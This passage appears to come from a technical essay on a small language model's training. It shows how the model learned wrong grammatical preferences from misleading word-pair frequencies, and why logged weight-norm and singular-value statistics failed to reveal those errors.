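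In 34 classes, the model on average preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late in training. In nine, it preferred the ungrammatical sentences early but the grammatical ones later. In the other 24, it preferred the ungrammatical sentences early and, on average, in the last 30% of the checkpoints, although in one of these classes it preferred the grammatical sentences by the end.

One of these classes includes the pair "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to". The second is ungrammatical, but "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English. Manna and colleagues suspect that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, and that misleading word pairs then give it a preference that is hard to undo later in training. They set aside ten of the 24 classes because the sentences were badly matched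 or the preference was weak. They judged that 12 of the remaining 14 fit this explanation, but had not yet tested it with a model of word pairs.

They also logged the query, key, value and output matrices of all 12 layers. The norms of the query and key matrices stayed within 5% of each other at every checkpoint. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of a matrix's squared norm fell from about 590 to between 550 and 575, and no matrix lost a direction completely. They concluded that "Training is proceeding healthily."

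Some of these readings are weaker evidence of health than they seem. If the query and key matrices grow together, the ratio of their norms stays at 1 however large the attention scores become. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value reached 100,000 to a million in some layers during the first 10,000 steps and then settled, so an alarm on that statistic would have gone off even though the run never diverged.

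The run did not fail numerically. The logged norms in different layers began to separate between steps 4,000 and 6,000, about when many of the grammatical preferences formed. But the right and wrong preferences emerged at similar times, with no significant difference between the two groups, so the separation was a sign that the model was becoming organized but not that it was organized correctly.

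The word "stuck" may be too strong. The listed settings include 32,000 steps of warmup, more than the whole run, so the learning rate would still have been rising at the end. The model was also less accurate overall than every other system in the comparison, including one that only counts sequences of five words. Longer training might have corrected some of the errors, but the statistics still failed to show that the model needed it.

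A spectral statistic can sometimes give a little information about what a model has learned. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers to apply two permutations in a row, then tested them on combinations they had not seen. Some models learned the rule and others memorized the training examples. A measure of how many directions the value matrices effectively use helped separate the two groups. But accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the measure, so one could not infer an expected accuracy from a reading. Results on a grammar test also do not divide so simply into two groups.

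Manna and colleagues logged weight matrices but not the attention each token received or the compatibility of its value. Those statistics might have looked different, but there is reason to doubt they would have exposed the errors. If following common word pairs lowers the loss on most of the logged text, the values behind this habit will look helpful there, even though they produce the wrong preference on rare constructions. An engineer could compute compatibilities on the difficult sentences instead, but would first have to know which sentences to use, and the grammar test would already reveal the errors on those.
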